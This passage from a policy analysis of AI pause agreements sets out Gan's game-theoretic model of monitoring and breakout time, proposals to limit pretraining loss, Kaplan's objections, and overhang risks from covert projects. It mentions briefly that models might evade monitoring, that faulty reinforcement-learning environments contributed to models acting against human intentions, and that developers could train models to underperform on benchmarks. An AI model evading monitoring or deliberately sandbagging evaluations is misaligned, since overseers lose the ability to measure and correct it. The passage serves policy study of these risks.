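Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, before subtracting 27 × m for monitoring at rate m. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring at a rate above about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The window drops below this at month 18.9, and from then on the countries prefer a race to the amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating.

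This is a low standard of safety, because at the minimum rate of monitoring a secret project has only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. That risk is enough to deter the countries in Gan's model, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce that chance to 10 percent at the beginning of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

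How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. A two-month delay before the other country can respond moves the end from month 18.9 to month 10.9, and doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the countries have equal compute and the one behind learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. But if both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

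Month 18.9 is an example of how such a date arises, not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides some of them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. When Gan uses risks of catastrophe simulated from the same scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even after catching the other country cheating, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter cheating.

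In Gan's model, compute grows fourfold a year, which shrinks the window. A chip cap would stop that growth, but the model doesn't include efficiency gains during the pause. If better algorithms leaked to a secret project and worked like additional research compute, they could also shrink the window. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would then shrink it somewhat faster than the model's compute growth does, even if neither country added a chip.

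Gan's result is also a reason to lower a chip cap before breakout time gets too short. The minimum rate of monitoring is inversely proportional to breakout time. In the 95-month case, breakout time falls by a factor of 36 in two years if the cap stays the same, so deterrence would require 36 times as many findings a month. Lowering the cap over time keeps the required rate constant, as long as inspectors can enforce the lower cap.

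### Limiting pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't need a forecast of algorithmic progress, because a developer whose methods become six times as efficient would reach the same limit with a sixth of the compute. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

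A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, was unsure that loss is exactly the right measure but thought it was much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the current acceleration in AI research.

#### Comparing developers that divide text differently

Developers usually report the average loss per token. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. One divides the text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and the other divides it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.75. The total loss is 225 for both, so they predict the text equally well. But a rule that forbids losses below 0.80 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second.

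According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, and several defenders of the proposal replied that the adjustment isn't hard. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used a measure that doesn't depend on how models divide text.

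Developers would also have to use the same test text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared test. The third party would have to keep the text secret, or developers could train their models on it.

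#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal lists the figures that Kaplan uses, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
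| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

If about half of progress doesn't show up in loss, as Ivanov found for open models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. That share might change if developers could improve their models only through later training and longer reasoning. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

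Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise the measured loss on purpose. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks that changes to training could make the number worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text that contains one but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective or added unusual data for a possibly legitimate reason.

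The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

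A loss limit would still have some use despite these objections. Larsen and colleagues think one would be good even as it stands, because the parties could improve the standard as they noticed problems. A limit that covered capability after later training would also count efficiency gains automatically, and it would miss less than a loss limit. But it would depend on benchmarks that become outdated, and developers could train a model to do badly on them.

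#### Declared models and covert projects

A covert project wouldn't submit its model for testing. Inspectors outside the project can look for its chips, buildings and power consumption, but nobody can measure a model's loss without access to the model. The limit would therefore bind companies that declare their models, but the length of a secret training run would still depend on the project's chips and algorithms.

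A loss limit could even shorten that run. Companies could keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from fully using, as Lorica notes in reporting Anthropic's concerns. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang and warn that it may be stolen or leaked. A company that broke the limit could also use the overhang to catch up quickly with the old trend. In the breakout formula, a leak of the overhang increases J, the one-off gain from methods that somebody already knows.

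Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, if companies move chips from research to serving customers, they can later move them back. An overhang makes a policy harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Under a chip cap, however, the leak to covert projects does direct harm, so it makes particular sense to limit algorithmic research as well, as Larsen and colleagues prefer.

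Loss measurements could still help the parties decide how fast to lower a chip cap. Suppose companies report the compute used to train each declared model, and the least compute used to reach a given loss falls from 10^26 FLOP one year to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The compute needed for pretraining has then fallen about sixfold, and the parties should divide the chip cap by at least six. They would need to cut it further if post-training had also become more efficient, or if they suspected that companies were leaving their best methods out of the models they declared.
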